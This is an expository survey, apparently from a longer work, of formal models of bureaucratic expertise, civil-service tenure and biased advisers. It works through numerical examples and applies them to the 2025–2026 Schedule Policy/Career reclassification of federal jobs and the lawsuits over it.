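| Bias 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 0.48 |
| Bias 0.6 | No level is enough |

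Gailmard and Patty suggest that Congress may prefer clerks where policy is simple or mostly concerns who gets what. If ω hardly varies, a zealot gains little by learning it, and Congress gains little from his knowledge.

Politicized competence can also look worse than it is. Because only experts stay, the officials who have served longer are the ones with expertise, and Congress gives them more discretion. An observer might mistake this for an ossified agency that rewards people just for years served.

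### Why the model has no neutral competence

American civil service reformers hoped for neutral competence, meaning experts who would serve any elected government without pressing their own views. An expert slacker would fit this description. He has no reason to resist Congress, so he would set x = −ω and give it an outcome of 0 every time, while an expert zealot would miss by 0.2 on average.

But a slacker never acquires expertise. In the example, he would give up 1.2 in utility for knowledge that affects only policy, which he doesn't care about, and then leave for the better-paid job anyway. More discretion doesn't change his decision. Secure tenure doesn't either, because he doesn't want to stay at the government wage. A higher wage for every official would persuade him to stay but not to learn. Congress can therefore get expertise only from officials with strong views about policy.

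This impossibility concerns incentives, and Gailmard and Patty do not claim that people are incapable of neutrality. It depends on a conflict of preferences, expertise that outside employers don't reward, and the absence of bonuses for learning. If zealots wanted exactly what Congress wants, they would learn and give Congress its ideal outcome. Gailmard and Patty accept this but regard complete agreement as exceptional.

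### Too many zealots

More zealots mean more expertise, but only up to a point. All zealots want the same policy, so each benefits when another learns ω. An expert who leaves gets the higher outside wage and may still get well-informed policy from his successor. Gailmard and Patty compare expert administration to a public good among zealots, which each enjoys whether or not he helped provide it. The more common zealots are, the more willing each is to leave the work to others.

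In the example, a zealot needs tenure security of at least 0.4/(0.7 − 0.8ζ) before he will learn, where ζ is the share of officials who are zealots. This threshold reaches 1 when three officials in eight are zealots. Above that share, no zealot learns even if his job is completely secure. Congress's loss over both periods is about 1.21 at exactly three in eight and jumps to 2 just above it.

The jump is this abrupt because Gailmard and Patty consider only pure-strategy equilibria, in which every zealot makes the same choice. Suppose half of all officials are zealots, jobs are completely secure, and each zealot learns with probability 3/4. Then three in eight officials become experts, and each zealot is just willing to learn. Congress does as well as it would if three in eight officials were zealots and all of them learned. Free-riding can therefore cancel the benefit of having more zealots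 without eliminating expertise.

### Bias and strength of conviction

Gailmard and Patty argue that a larger bias, b, has two opposite effects on learning. It makes Congress less willing to give discretion, and if b is large enough, Congress gives none and nobody learns. But a larger bias also gives zealots more reason to learn, because they more strongly dislike the alternative, in which a newcomer with little discretion sets policy close to what Congress wants.

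The second effect is easy to see if Congress doesn't adjust its limits. Suppose ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2, experts have full discretion, and newcomers have none. If a zealot with a bias of 0.1 leaves the job to a newcomer, the outcome misses his ideal point by 0.26 on average. With a bias of 0.4, the average miss is 0.41. Either zealot gets exactly what he wants if he becomes an expert and stays, so the more biased one has more reason to do so.

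In the example with two states, though, bias only discourages learning. Congress gives newcomers and experts the same limit of 1, which hinders a more biased zealot more often than it helps him. Knowing ω is worth 1 − b/2 per period to a zealot with bias b, which is 0.9 when b is 0.2 and 0.7 when b is 0.6. Once b exceeds about 0.56, no amount of tenure security makes him learn. Whether bias encourages or discourages learning therefore depends on how much more discretion experts get than newcomers.

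Zealots differ from slackers in how much they care about policy, not in how far their ideal points lie from Congress's. In the example, a zealot who put a quarter more weight on policy would learn if ρ were at least about 0.29, compared with 0.74 for an ordinary zealot. The 2004 draft describes the legislature's ideal official as one who shares its preferred outcome and cares intensely about achieving it. It also notes that a form of the ally principle holds in the model. In the example, a zealot with a bias of 0.2 learns more readily than one with a bias of 0.4 and produces outcomes closer to what Congress wants. The model therefore supports choosing committed officials over indifferent ones, but it gives no general reason to prefer a distant zealot to a close one.

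### Low pay and other rewards for learning

Slackers leave because government pays less than the outside job. If the pay were equal, they would have no reason to leave, and each would hold a job that could go to a newcomer who might be a zealot. In the example, replacing an ignorant slacker with a newcomer reduces Congress's expected loss from 1 to 0.84. But a large pay gap makes experts leave too, so Congress wants pay only slightly below the outside wage. Gailmard and Patty admit that people have long debated whether government pays less. For senior managers and analysts, they rely on a 1997 Congressional Budget Office memorandum, and for the late nineteenth century, on indirect evidence.

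Their more important assumption is that influence over policy is officials' only reward for learning. A bonus for experts who stayed would make slackers learn if it covered the pay gap plus the cost of learning divided by ρ. In the example, the smallest such bonus is 1.3 when jobs are completely secure. Congress would then get neutral competence. Gailmard and Patty exclude bonuses because the American civil service introduced explicit financial incentives only recently and on a small scale. They add that discretion, unlike a bonus, would still work if Congress couldn't see who had learned. Only an expert zealot would stay for lower pay, so Congress could infer expertise from the decision to stay.

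Outside employers might also pay for expertise. Gailmard and Patty allow public service to raise an official's outside wage, as when a regulator moves to the industry he regulated, provided that learning doesn't raise it enough to tempt slackers to learn. If learning raised the outside wage by more than 1.2 in the example, slackers would learn and would use their knowledge as Congress wished while in office. But zealots would then gain more by leaving than by staying, so no experts would stay in office.

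Tummers objects that officials who don't care about policy may still learn because their colleagues expect them to. If an ignorant slacker would lose more than 1.2 from his colleagues' disapproval, he would learn without any bonus or discretion, though Congress would still have to match his outside wage to keep him. Some neutral competence could therefore exist in an agency with strong professional norms. The impossibility result applies to agencies where officials can gain only policy influence by learning.

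### Newly hired zealots in the last period

Gailmard and Patty assume that a zealot hired in the second period learns if first-period zealots do. In the example, he would give up 1.2 for a one-period benefit of 0.8, so he has no reason to learn. They concede that this behavior is not credible within two periods, but defend it as a shortcut for modeling a government that never ends, where every newcomer can expect a second period. They state, without giving the proof, that their equilibria carry over to that setting.

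They also describe it as the hardest case for their theory. If a zealot knew that no successor would learn, he would be more eager to stay. The condition in the example becomes 0.8 + 0.7ρ ≥ 1.2, so the required tenure security falls from 0.74 to 0.57, and the main argument for tenure still holds. But the condition no longer includes ζ, because without expert successors there is nobody to free-ride on. The result that too many zealots lead to clerkship therefore depends entirely on this assumption.

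The cost of learning, c, affects who becomes an expert, but for given levels of discretion it does not affect which experts leave. Gailmard and Patty incorrectly state that an expert is less likely to stay if learning is more costly. He has already incurred c by the time he chooses, and it does not appear in his actual comparison of staying with leaving. It enters their result only because they replace the value of knowing ω for one period with c, which is larger, to get a simpler condition that guarantees he stays.

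### Whether commitment would help

Gailmard and Patty claim that Congress would gain nothing by committing in advance to levels of discretion. This is right when the learning condition already holds, because zealots then learn and Congress gives everyone exactly the discretion it wants to give.

It is wrong when the condition narrowly fails. If ρ is 0.7 in the example, the left side of the condition is 1.178, just short of the cost of 1.2, and the third proposition predicts clerkship, with a loss to Congress of 2. If Congress could promise experts a limit of 1.063 instead of 1, zealots would learn, and Congress's loss would fall to about 1.59. The higher limit would allow slightly more drift, worth about 0.004 in expectation.

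The 2004 draft included this option. In that version, the legislature offers a contract that fixes discretion in both periods. If its preferred contract doesn't lead zealots to learn, it chooses the best one that does, unless clerkship is better. In the 2007 article, Congress instead sets discretion afresh each period, so the option is no longer available. This change makes the theory's treatment of promises more realistic, but it doesn't show that promises would be useless.

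Congress can induce learning even without a promise about the future, because it sets D1 before the official decides whether to learn. If it raised his first-period limit to about 1.045, he would learn at ρ = 0.7, again with a loss to Congress of about 0.004. The third proposition leaves this out because it uses the levels of discretion that are best given what officials will do, and doesn't account for how a different level might change what they do. By raising D1 to full discretion, Congress could induce learning with a tenure security as low as 0.37. If it could also promise experts full discretion in the second period, 0.27 would be enough, so commitment would still help.

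In the example, limiting newcomers' discretion to make seniority more attractive leaves a zealot less willing to learn. With a limit of 0.6 for newcomers, a zealot with a completely secure job would bear a cost of at most 1.18 to learn, compared with 1.34 when the limit is 1. He loses more in his own first period than he gains from his successor's tighter limits.

Under the draft's contract, when Congress is giving zealots just enough discretion to make them learn, it can give them less if their jobs are more secure. With ρ at 0.7 it has to promise experts a limit of 1.063, but with ρ at 0.75 a limit of 1 is enough. Tenure and extra discretion can therefore substitute for each other, although zealots need at least some of both. The draft suggests that this is consistent with officials "doing less" after they gain job security. It also suggests that some discretion needs no promise, because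 the bureaucracy is too large for politicians to control all of it.

### What the book adds

Gailmard and Patty extended the argument in their 2013 book, *Learning While Governing*, which examines how politicians can give agencies enough autonomy to develop expertise without letting them stray too far. According to Tummers's summary, officials learn when they care about policy content, can influence it and have secure jobs. The book combines formal models with historical narratives, including the federal government's shift from party-based job rotation to protected careers.

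The book also covers more than how officials acquire expertise. According to its table of contents, later parts deal with how presidents and Congress get advice from their agents, and how agencies get information from the interests they regulate, using the Securities and Exchange Commission as a case. An official who has learned ω still has to tell others what he knows, and the firms he regulates may know things he doesn't. In a comment for the publisher, the political scientist William Howell took the book's lesson to be that institutions which solve some of these problems unavoidably make others worse.

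In *Why Are Pandemics Ideological?*, Clark and Patty (2020) apply the link between discretion and expertise to disasters. An elected government may pursue its policy goals in ways that reduce expertise, leaving it with less when a disaster comes.

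## Civil service protection and the recruitment of committed experts

In Gailmard and Patty's model, zealots acquire expertise only if they expect to stay in their jobs long enough to use it. American officials came to expect this gradually, and presidents did as much as Congress to bring that about.

### How American officials got tenure

*The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy* (Johnson and Libecap 1994) reports that the federal government had about 130,000 employees in 1883, and that the president could appoint and remove most of them. Parties used the jobs to reward their supporters. In 1881 a disappointed job-seeker shot President James Garfield, and Congress responded with the Pendleton Act of 1883. The Act required competitive examinations for about one federal job in ten and let presidents extend the requirement to more jobs. It also barred supervisors from firing people for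 refusing to give a party money or work, but it gave officials no general protection against dismissal.

That protection began with an 1897 executive order in which President William McKinley told agencies not to remove anyone from an examined post without just cause and written charges. Congress put a similar rule into law in 1912, and in 1962 an order by President John F. Kennedy gave most career officials the appeal rights that veterans already had. Presidents also added posts to the examined list by order. Some did so as they left office, which stopped the next president from replacing the supporters they had hired.

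Gailmard and Patty's argument concerns tenure, not selection by examination, but the two are hard to separate in this history. Although McKinley's order came 14 years after the Pendleton Act, presidents kept adding posts to the list, so many officials came under both rules at the same time. An order is also a weaker commitment than a statute, because the next president can revoke it without Congress.

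Johnson and Libecap explain tenure by conflict between the president and Congress, without reference to learning. Both have authority over the bureaucracy, and each fears that the other will use it to serve its own voters. Both therefore accepted rules that keep either from manipulating career officials, and federal unions later pressed for more protection. Tenure could still encourage officials to learn, even if Johnson and Libecap are right about why politicians granted it. But they also argue that the rules block legitimate control, because pay and promotion depend on years served and supervisors can do little about people who perform badly. The rules therefore protect the officials Gailmard and Patty call slackers as well as those they call zealots.

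Congress tried a compromise in 1978, when it created the Senior Executive Service for top career managers. Its members gave up some job protections in return for performance pay. President Ronald Reagan later used the new flexibility to replace some of them with people his administration thought more loyal.

### Wages and promotion standards

Officials in Gailmard and Patty's model have one job at one wage. Cameron and colleagues' *Public Sector Personnel Economics* adds a career ladder. A recruit starts as a clerk, can acquire expertise at a cost, and becomes a manager if he meets a promotion standard. Managers develop policy projects and recommend them to a politically appointed boss. She can't promise not to meddle, and she can't write a contract that rewards good policy work, but courts will enforce published wages and promotion standards.

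A simplified version of the model shows how promotion sorts people. Suppose promotion raises pay by 0.3, and a manager who exerts effort a, with disutility a²/2, finds a project with probability a. A zealot values the project at 1. If the boss approves whatever the zealot recommends, the zealot sets a at 1 and gains 0.5 from the work itself, so he will accept a disutility of up to 0.8 to win promotion. A slacker doesn't value the project and gains only the raise, so he will accept no more than 0.3. If meeting the promotion standard involves a disutility between 0.3 and 0.8, zealots become expert managers and slackers remain clerks.

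This works for jobs such as meat inspection and air traffic control, where the skills have little value elsewhere. Bank examiners and antitrust lawyers learn skills that outside employers will pay for, so even slackers have a reason to train. In these jobs, the agency has to keep the zealots after promoting them. If a trained manager could earn 0.4 more outside, slackers would leave, but zealots would stay because the work is worth 0.5 to them.

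Political control weakens both kinds of sorting. The boss can hire her own staff to review what managers recommend, which Cameron and colleagues call politicization. Suppose she reviews every project and rejects the one in five that suit a zealot but not her. His optimal effort falls to 0.8 and his gain from the work falls to 0.32. The most he will now bear for promotion is 0.62, and if he has an outside offer worth 0.4, he leaves along with the slackers.

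She may still want the review. If a suitable project is worth 1 to her and an unsuitable one is worth −1, reviewing everything raises her expected payoff from a given manager from 0.60 to 0.64. If an unsuitable project is worth −0.3, reviewing everything lowers her expected payoff from 0.74 to 0.64. Neither comparison counts the managers who leave or never train. Cameron and colleagues conclude that well-designed wages and standards reduce the conflict between control and expertise but can't remove it.

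Two bureaus of the Treasury Department illustrate the two kinds of agency. The Office of Public Debt runs bond auctions and keeps the accounts of the federal debt, while the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency examines banks. In 2011, 4.6 percent of Public Debt's employees left government, compared with 8.7 percent of the Comptroller's. Many of those who left the Comptroller's office did so in their first ten years of service, when examiners take a professional examination that demonstrates their knowledge to private employers. Among employees with 20 to 25 years of service, 8 percent earned more than $150,000 at Public Debt, compared with 38 percent at the Comptroller's office.

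These differences fit the model, but one would also expect them if every employee cared only about money. Turnover figures don't measure whether the bank examiners who stayed cared more about policy than those who left.

### Presidents who make policy themselves

Officials with secure jobs can still quit. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) models a president who develops policy in the White House and gives it to an agency to carry out. Agency officials can also work on proposals, but the president chooses among them. A zealot who dislikes the result can either help implement it or leave with what Cameron and de Figueiredo call clean hands. Leaving doesn't change the policy, and he loses any influence over later ones.

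One might expect a president's most extreme opponents to leave first. In the model, they often stay and moderates leave. Suppose that left-wing presidents always impose a policy of −1 and right-wing presidents a policy of 1, and that each side has an even chance of winning the next election. An official suffers a loss of 0.3 if he carries out a policy more than 0.5 from his own ideal point, and gains 1 if he carries out a closer one. Under a left-wing president, an official at 0.9 expects

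−0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.2

from waiting for the election, so he stays. An official at 0.3 dislikes what both presidents do. Waiting would cost him 0.3 for nothing, so he quits.

In the full model, some moderates may still stay when a president on their side insists on something too extreme, because they hope to draft a milder policy after he wins again. Over several changes of party, though, the agency loses many of its moderate zealots. Extreme zealots remain, along with slackers who don't mind what they implement.

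In the model, tenure keeps moderates in government only if they also keep their influence. Nobody is at risk of dismissal, but moderates leave when they lose influence. This complicates the ally principle, because an official near the center may be the closest available ally for a long series of presidents from both parties, yet a series of extreme presidents drives him out. Each president still has a reason to centralize, because he gets more of the policies he wants now and much of the harm falls on his successors.

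Cameron and de Figueiredo begin with the departures of 2017. They cite a report that more than half of the career diplomats in the two highest ranks of the Foreign Service left that year. The EPA lost senior officials with 33 to 40 years of service. Many people with careers that long could have retired under any president, so the examples can't show how many left in protest.

In the model, the official also cannot delay or undermine a policy he dislikes. People who favor easier dismissal worry most about this kind of sabotage.

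### Evidence from federal careers

Whether officials acquire expertise is harder to observe than whether they leave. In *Politicization and Expertise* (2019), Mark Richardson used a survey of federal executives and found that politicization was associated with a greater readiness to leave and less investment in expertise. This is the closest evidence to Gailmard and Patty's mechanism, because it concerns the decision to acquire expertise. But it relies on self-reports and leaves out officials who had already quit. The causation could also run partly the other way, if appointees bypass career officials who seem less interested in the work.

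*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis, 2021) studied actual departures using personnel records covering millions of federal employees between 1988 and 2011. Senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, especially at the start of a term and in agencies whose views were far from the new president's. Some lower-ranking executives also appeared to stay longer because the vacancies gave them hope of promotion.

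These results support the idea that senior officials care about policy or influence, since an election changes both but leaves their pay much the same. The study doesn't test whether moderates leave first, because it measures views by agency, and an agency may contain both moderates and extremists. The records also don't show what the departing officials knew. Some may have left because new appointees moved them to worse jobs.

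In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to measure the politics of individual officials. Political appointees entered and left government with presidents of their party, but career civil servants as a whole showed no such cycle. The two findings about turnover are compatible because senior executives are a small part of the civil service and have more influence to lose than most of their colleagues.

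Spenkuch and his coauthors then looked at procurement officers, who manage government contracts. They compared the same officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party and of the other party, which rules out fixed differences in ability between Democrats and Republicans as an explanation. When the president came from the other party, cost overruns rose by about 8 percent of the average overrun. If contracts normally ran 10 percent over budget, a mismatched officer's contracts would run about 10.8 percent over.

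Nobody's ideal point includes a cost overrun, so the larger overruns look like slack rather than policy drift. Spenkuch and his coauthors attribute them to lower morale. An official who cared only about pay would have no reason to work differently under a different president, so the result suggests that many procurement officers are not slackers in Gailmard and Patty's sense. It also gives a president some reason to prefer officials from his own party. But the study compares the same experienced officer under different presidents, while a president who dismissed him would get a newcomer. The study doesn't show whether an 8 percent larger overrun outweighs the loss of his experience.

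The three studies support the claims that influence helps to keep senior officials and that their commitment affects their work. The evidence that tenure itself makes people learn is weaker, because none of the studies compares otherwise similar officials with and without job protection.

### Schedule F and Schedule Policy/Career

A change in American policy may eventually provide that comparison. In October 2020 President Donald Trump created a category called Schedule F, under which agencies could more easily dismiss career officials in policy-related posts. The order never took effect in practice, and President Joe Biden revoked it in 2021. His administration reinforced the old protections with a rule in April 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Signs Executive Order Transferring 8,000 Feds Into Schedule Policy/Career*. Trump restored the order with amendments on his first day back in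 office in January 2025, and the category became Schedule Policy/Career.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment rules, issued the final rule in February 2026. About 94 percent of the comments on its initial proposal opposed the change, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026). OPM says that officials in the new category lose the usual procedures before a dismissal and the right to appeal it. The ban on firing people for their politics or for whistleblowing remains, but the officials' own agencies will enforce it instead of the Office of Special Counsel (OPM, 2026).

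The rule required a separate presidential order to move any posts, and Trump issued one on June 3, 2026. It covered just under 8,000 positions, far fewer than the 50,000 that OPM had expected. About 97 percent are at grade GS-15, the top of the general pay scale, or above. They include regulation writers, policy advisers, heads of regional offices and chief information officers. The president could already dismiss about 4,000 political appointees at will, so the order roughly tripled the number of such jobs in a workforce of about 2 million, according to WXXI News' *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026).

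The number of positions may grow. Officials told reporters in June that they had no current plans to add positions but did not rule it out. By August, some agencies were advertising jobs as belonging to the category or planned for it, according to an analysis by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service reported in *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026).

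### The arguments for and against removal at will

Scott Kupor, OPM's director, defends the change on democratic grounds, arguing that voters elect the president and he needs senior officials who will carry out his lawful directives. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026), the rule states that the president considers "policy resistance" a significant problem. Supporters also want agencies to be able to act quickly when someone performs badly, as Bannan argues for the campaign group Americans for Prosperity in *OPM's Final "Schedule Policy/Career" Rule is Published* (2026).

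Both arguments have counterparts in the theory. An official with secure tenure can let policy drift, and discretion is hard to take back once he has it. Tenure also protects officials who have learned nothing. In Gailmard and Patty's model, the principal gains by replacing an ignorant slacker but would willingly keep an expert zealot. If presidents behaved that way, they would use the power to dismiss at will to remove slackers and would leave experts in place.

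Opponents reply that presidents will use the power differently. Protect Democracy's *Defending civil servants and their ability to work for the American people* (2025), which explains a lawsuit against the policy, argues that the policy lets the administration replace experts with political supporters and deprives the public of the experts' knowledge. Gailmard and Patty's model leads to another objection, which applies even if few people are dismissed. Officials decide whether to learn before they know who the next president will be. In the model's two-state example, if their chance of keeping the job fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the highest cost a zealot would bear to learn would fall from about 1.29 to 1.07. This is below the actual cost of 1.2, so nobody would learn.

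Much therefore depends on whom supervisors would dismiss. Kupor says that officials may hold any political views as long as these don't interfere with lawful orders, and that there are no loyalty tests. But a supervisor may find it hard to tell resistance from expert disagreement. A zealot who objects to a rule because it is badly designed can look much like one who objects to its purpose. If supervisors often mistake disagreement for resistance, removal at will threatens zealots, who acquire expertise, more than slackers, who raise no objections.

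After the June order, an employee at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said they had stopped challenging scientific methods and interpretations for fear of dismissal, according to International Business Times UK's *'Now I Can't Say Anything'*. One interview can't show how common this reaction is, but it points to a problem that departure figures would miss, since an expert who stays but keeps quiet is of little use to a principal who relies on his advice.

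The gains would also arrive before the losses. Most of the 8,000 officials already have their expertise and would keep it if their status changed, so a president could get more obedience from them at once and lose little knowledge unless they left. Incentives would change most for people a few grades below, who must decide whether to spend years preparing for jobs that are no longer secure. If they learn less, the effect will appear when they are due to take over, probably under another president.

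OPM says that the hiring process for the reclassified posts will stay the same, but Bannan writes that administrations will fill them outside the civil service system. Separately, more than 70,000 federal job postings asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and priorities. Common Dreams' *Federal Court Blocks Trump's 'Loyalty Question' on Civil Service Job Applications* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the question because it probably violated applicants' right to free speech. The judge did not stop agencies from using answers they already had.

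The ally principle favors choosing officials who share the president's views, but an essay about executive orders is a poor way to find them. Slackers who want the job and opponents willing to lie can both praise any order, so the essay mainly discourages honest opponents.

### Litigation and departures by late 2026

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits claim that the new category is illegal. In one case, the Government Accountability Project and an association of federal employees argue that the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 limits at-will employment to political appointees, and that the government can't strip current employees of their protections without due process. They first sued in February 2025 and updated their complaint after the June order. In August 2026, the government asked the court to dismiss the case, and the plaintiffs filed their opposition on October 23. The docket in the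 Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management* shows no ruling on the merits by the end of October.

A separate dispute could matter more for tenure in the long run. The administration has also fired officials outside Schedule Policy/Career on the theory that Article II of the Constitution gives the president a removal power that Congress cannot restrict. Judge Jesse Furman rejected the theory in October 2026 (Wagner 2026, *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*). In December another judge let a fired immigration judge's challenge go ahead (Wagner 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*). If higher courts accepted the theory, Congress could no longer promise these officials tenure by statute. They would have to rely on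 each president's restraint, which is the problem tenure is meant to solve.

Little evidence has emerged on how many experts the new category has driven away. One National Institutes of Health employee who had expected to stay until retirement started looking for another job after reclassification. According to a union-led survey that Government Executive reported in December, the diplomatic workforce had shrunk by about 25 percent under the second Trump administration. That figure reflects far more than one change in employment rules, so it can't isolate the effect of removal at will.

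Members of Congress asked the president in July how many people he had reclassified, by what criteria, and how he would judge whether the policy had worked, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Demand Answers From Trump on Schedule Policy/Career*. Rob Shriver of Democracy Forward, a group that is suing over the policy, says that some employees lost their protections while people in similar posts elsewhere kept them. Comparing the two groups' training and departures over several years would test the tenure argument more directly than the earlier studies did, provided that agencies didn't choose the posts because of who held them. The comparison would also require detailed personnel records, and in late 2026 OPM took workforce data off its website while it reviewed whether two public dashboards had revealed more than it intended.

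## Why a decision-maker can gain from a biased adviser

When a principal makes the decision herself, an adviser's views affect policy only through what he tells her. If she can't check what he says, a close ally can credibly tell her more than a distant one, as Crawford and Sobel showed. She may still want an adviser with a known bias, because his recommendations can be more informative than a neutral adviser's or because he investigates harder.

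### Recommendations against an adviser's own leaning

Suppose the principal has to choose between two policies, A and B, and thinks that A is right with probability 0.7. If she follows her own judgment, she errs 30% of the time. A neutral adviser who errs 35% of the time, whichever policy is right, can't help her. When he recommends B, the probability that B is right rises only to

0.3 × 0.65 / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) ≈ 0.44,

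so she chooses A whatever he says.

Another adviser favors A. He recommends B in 40% of the cases where B is right and in only 5% of the cases where A is right. When he does recommend B, the probability that B is right rises to 0.77, and she changes her mind. Her chance of error falls to

0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215.

Calvert (1985) makes this argument in *The value of biased information*. The second adviser is only slightly more accurate than the first, since his error rates of 60% and 5% average 32.5%. If he recognized B only 35% of the time, his average would be 35%, the same as the neutral adviser's, and the decision-maker's chance of error would still fall to 0.23.

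The second adviser leans the same way as the principal, so his recommendation of B is surprising enough to change her choice. An equally biased adviser who favors B would not change it. He recommends B in 95% of the cases where B is right and in 60% of the cases where A is right. When he recommends B, the probability that B is right rises only to 0.40, so she still chooses A, as she does when he recommends A. Calvert concluded that a rational decision-maker should sometimes consult sources that support her existing view, a habit that psychologists call selective exposure or bolstering. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, where leaders have to answer for their mistakes. If an adviser who usually supports military action opposes a particular strike, his objection is a stronger warning to the leader than a neutral adviser's would be.

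An opposed adviser can still be the better choice if he is much more reliable. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, study sources that report the truth when they know it and their favorite answer when they don't, so a report against a source's own bias is conclusive. Suppose the principal's prior is 0.7 on the answer the supportive source favors. She should then consult the opposed source only if its error rate when its favorite is wrong is less than 3/7 of the supportive source's error rate when that source's favorite is wrong.

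Montanari and Nunnari tested this on 201 Americans who had to guess the color of a ball drawn from an urn. When the two sources were equally reliable, participants chose the one that favored the more likely color in about two-thirds of decisions, as the theory recommends. In another version, eight of the ten balls were blue. The source that favored blue wrongly reported blue for 70% of red balls, and the source that favored red wrongly reported red for 30% of blue balls. The first source was still more useful, because following it led to errors 14% of the time, compared with 20% for the best possible use of the second. But participants chose the first source in only 24% of decisions. They seem to have picked the more reliable source without considering how likely each color was.

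In Calvert's argument, the principal acts on the recommendation alone, so she doesn't need evidence she can check. But the adviser must sometimes recommend B. If he gained from A regardless of the facts, he would always recommend A, and she would learn nothing from him.

She also has to know which way he leans. If he is equally likely to favor A or B, he recommends B in 67.5% of the cases where B is right and in 32.5% of the cases where A is right. To her, he is no different from a neutral adviser who errs 32.5% of the time, so she ignores him. However, *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) finds that making an expert disclose his bias hurts the decision-maker if the bias is small and he is unlikely to be informed. Otherwise disclosure helps her, but the expert prefers not to disclose and won't do so voluntarily.

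A principal may also cause her adviser's slant. According to *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009), a sufficiently biased policymaker receives information that takes on her own bias. Advisers may therefore agree with a leader because she sensibly chose such advisers, as in Calvert's model, or because they are responding to her strong views.

### An adviser who disagrees about the facts

Calvert's adviser already has his information, but the adviser in Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009) has to look for it. He and the principal want the same policy in every state but disagree about which states are likely. The paper opens with the example of Galileo, whose contemporaries objected that a moving earth would leave falling objects behind. Galileo replied that someone shut inside a smoothly sailing boat can't tell whether it is moving. A scientist who already agreed with his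 audience would have had less reason to work out that answer.

Suppose Congress and the EPA both want the pollution limit that best balances health against cost. Call this limit t (in the spatial model, t is −ω). Congress expects t to be 0, while the EPA suspects that the pollutant is more dangerous and expects t to be 1. Each side's uncertainty about t has a variance of 1. A study would measure t with an error that also has a variance of 1, so each side would give the study and its own estimate equal weight. If the study's result were s, Congress would set a limit of s/2 and the EPA would prefer s/2 + 1/2, so the study would halve their disagreement.

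Without a study, Congress sets the limit at 0, and the EPA expects a loss of 2, half from uncertainty about t and half because it thinks Congress's estimate is wrong. With a study, it expects a loss of 0.75. The study is therefore worth 1.25 to the EPA, compared with only 0.5 to an agency that shared Congress's estimate. Che and Kartik call the difference of 0.75 the persuasion motive. The EPA expects the evidence to move Congress towards its own view. (Congress expects the opposite, since it thinks the EPA is wrong.)

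The disadvantage is that the EPA may hide what it finds. Suppose it can't falsify a study but can claim not to have one. If a study would lead Congress to set a limit of −0.4, the EPA would want 0.1, so it prefers to say nothing and let Congress set a limit near 0. If the study would lead Congress to set a limit of −1.5, the EPA would want −1, so it discloses the study because −1.5 is closer to −1 than 0 is.

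Congress knows this and treats silence as a sign that the EPA may have found something inconvenient, so it sets a limit slightly below 0 when it sees no study. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect. It gives the EPA another reason to investigate, because Congress treats an agency that found nothing the same as one that is hiding a study.

To compare the two effects, suppose that the effort needed to find a study with probability e lowers the agency's payoff by 2e², and that e can be at most 0.9. Congress's loss is 1 if it decides without advice.

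| Adviser | Chance of finding a study | Congress's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Congress's estimate | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| Expects 1, can't hide a study | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Expects 1, can hide a study | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Expects 1 and makes the decision | 0.13 | 1.84 |

Congress estimates that the disagreeing agency would hide about 39% of the studies it found. Congress would still see a study about 23% of the time, nearly twice as often as with the like-minded agency.

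Che and Kartik prove that some disagreement is always better for Congress than none, however imprecise the evidence. When the disagreement is small, halving it cuts the persuasion motive to a quarter and the loss from concealment to about an eighth. So as disagreement rises from zero, the gain from the adviser's extra effort at first exceeds the loss from concealment. If the adviser's effort were fixed, Congress would want an adviser who shared its estimate exactly.

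### Different beliefs compared with different preferences

The adviser in this argument has b = 0. An adviser who shares the principal's estimate but wants a policy stricter by b in every state doesn't expect evidence to move her towards him on average. When she can see whether he has found anything, the study is worth 0.5 to him whatever his bias, so she gains nothing from the bias. When he can hide a study, the prejudicial effect makes him work somewhat harder, but for small biases the loss from concealment is about as large as the gain. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, the principal does worse as the adviser's bias rises from zero, and she does better than with an unbiased adviser only when the bias exceeds about 1.4, roughly twice the standard deviation of what she doesn't know.

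This argument therefore weakens the ally principle, as a claim about preferences, less than the title *Opinions as Incentives* might suggest. A principal who wants more effort from an adviser should first look for someone who shares her goals but has different expectations about the facts.

Preferences do matter when combined with different beliefs. If the EPA expects t to be 1 and also wants a limit 0.5 stricter than Congress does, a study that it can't hide is worth 1.75 to it instead of 1.25, because it expects the evidence to support what it already wants. Che and Kartik call such an adviser a zealot, though Gailmard and Patty use the word differently. If the EPA expects t to be 1 but wants a limit 0.5 laxer, the study is worth only 0.75 to it, but once it has a study, it wants the same limit as Congress and so hides nothing. An industry economist who thinks a pollutant is more dangerous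 than Congress does might be such an adviser. If Congress could find someone whose belief and opposing preference were both twice as far from its own, he would value the study at 1.5 and still hide nothing.

### What the principal has to know and check

The persuasion motive depends on the adviser knowing the principal's opinion. If he can't hide a study, she doesn't need to know his opinion, because she can read the study herself. The prejudicial effect depends on her knowing which way he leans, since otherwise she wouldn't know what he might be hiding when he reports nothing. Che and Kartik add that a person can make a debating partner work harder by playing devil's advocate, provided the partner doesn't know that person's real opinion.

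The evidence has to be at least partly checkable. Che and Kartik argue that both effects remain if an adviser can distort his findings with some difficulty, as long as precise evidence is harder to distort than vague evidence. An adviser who disagrees with the principal then has a reason to make his evidence more precise. But if he could invent a study as easily as he could report a real one, she would have no reason to trust him more when he presented one.

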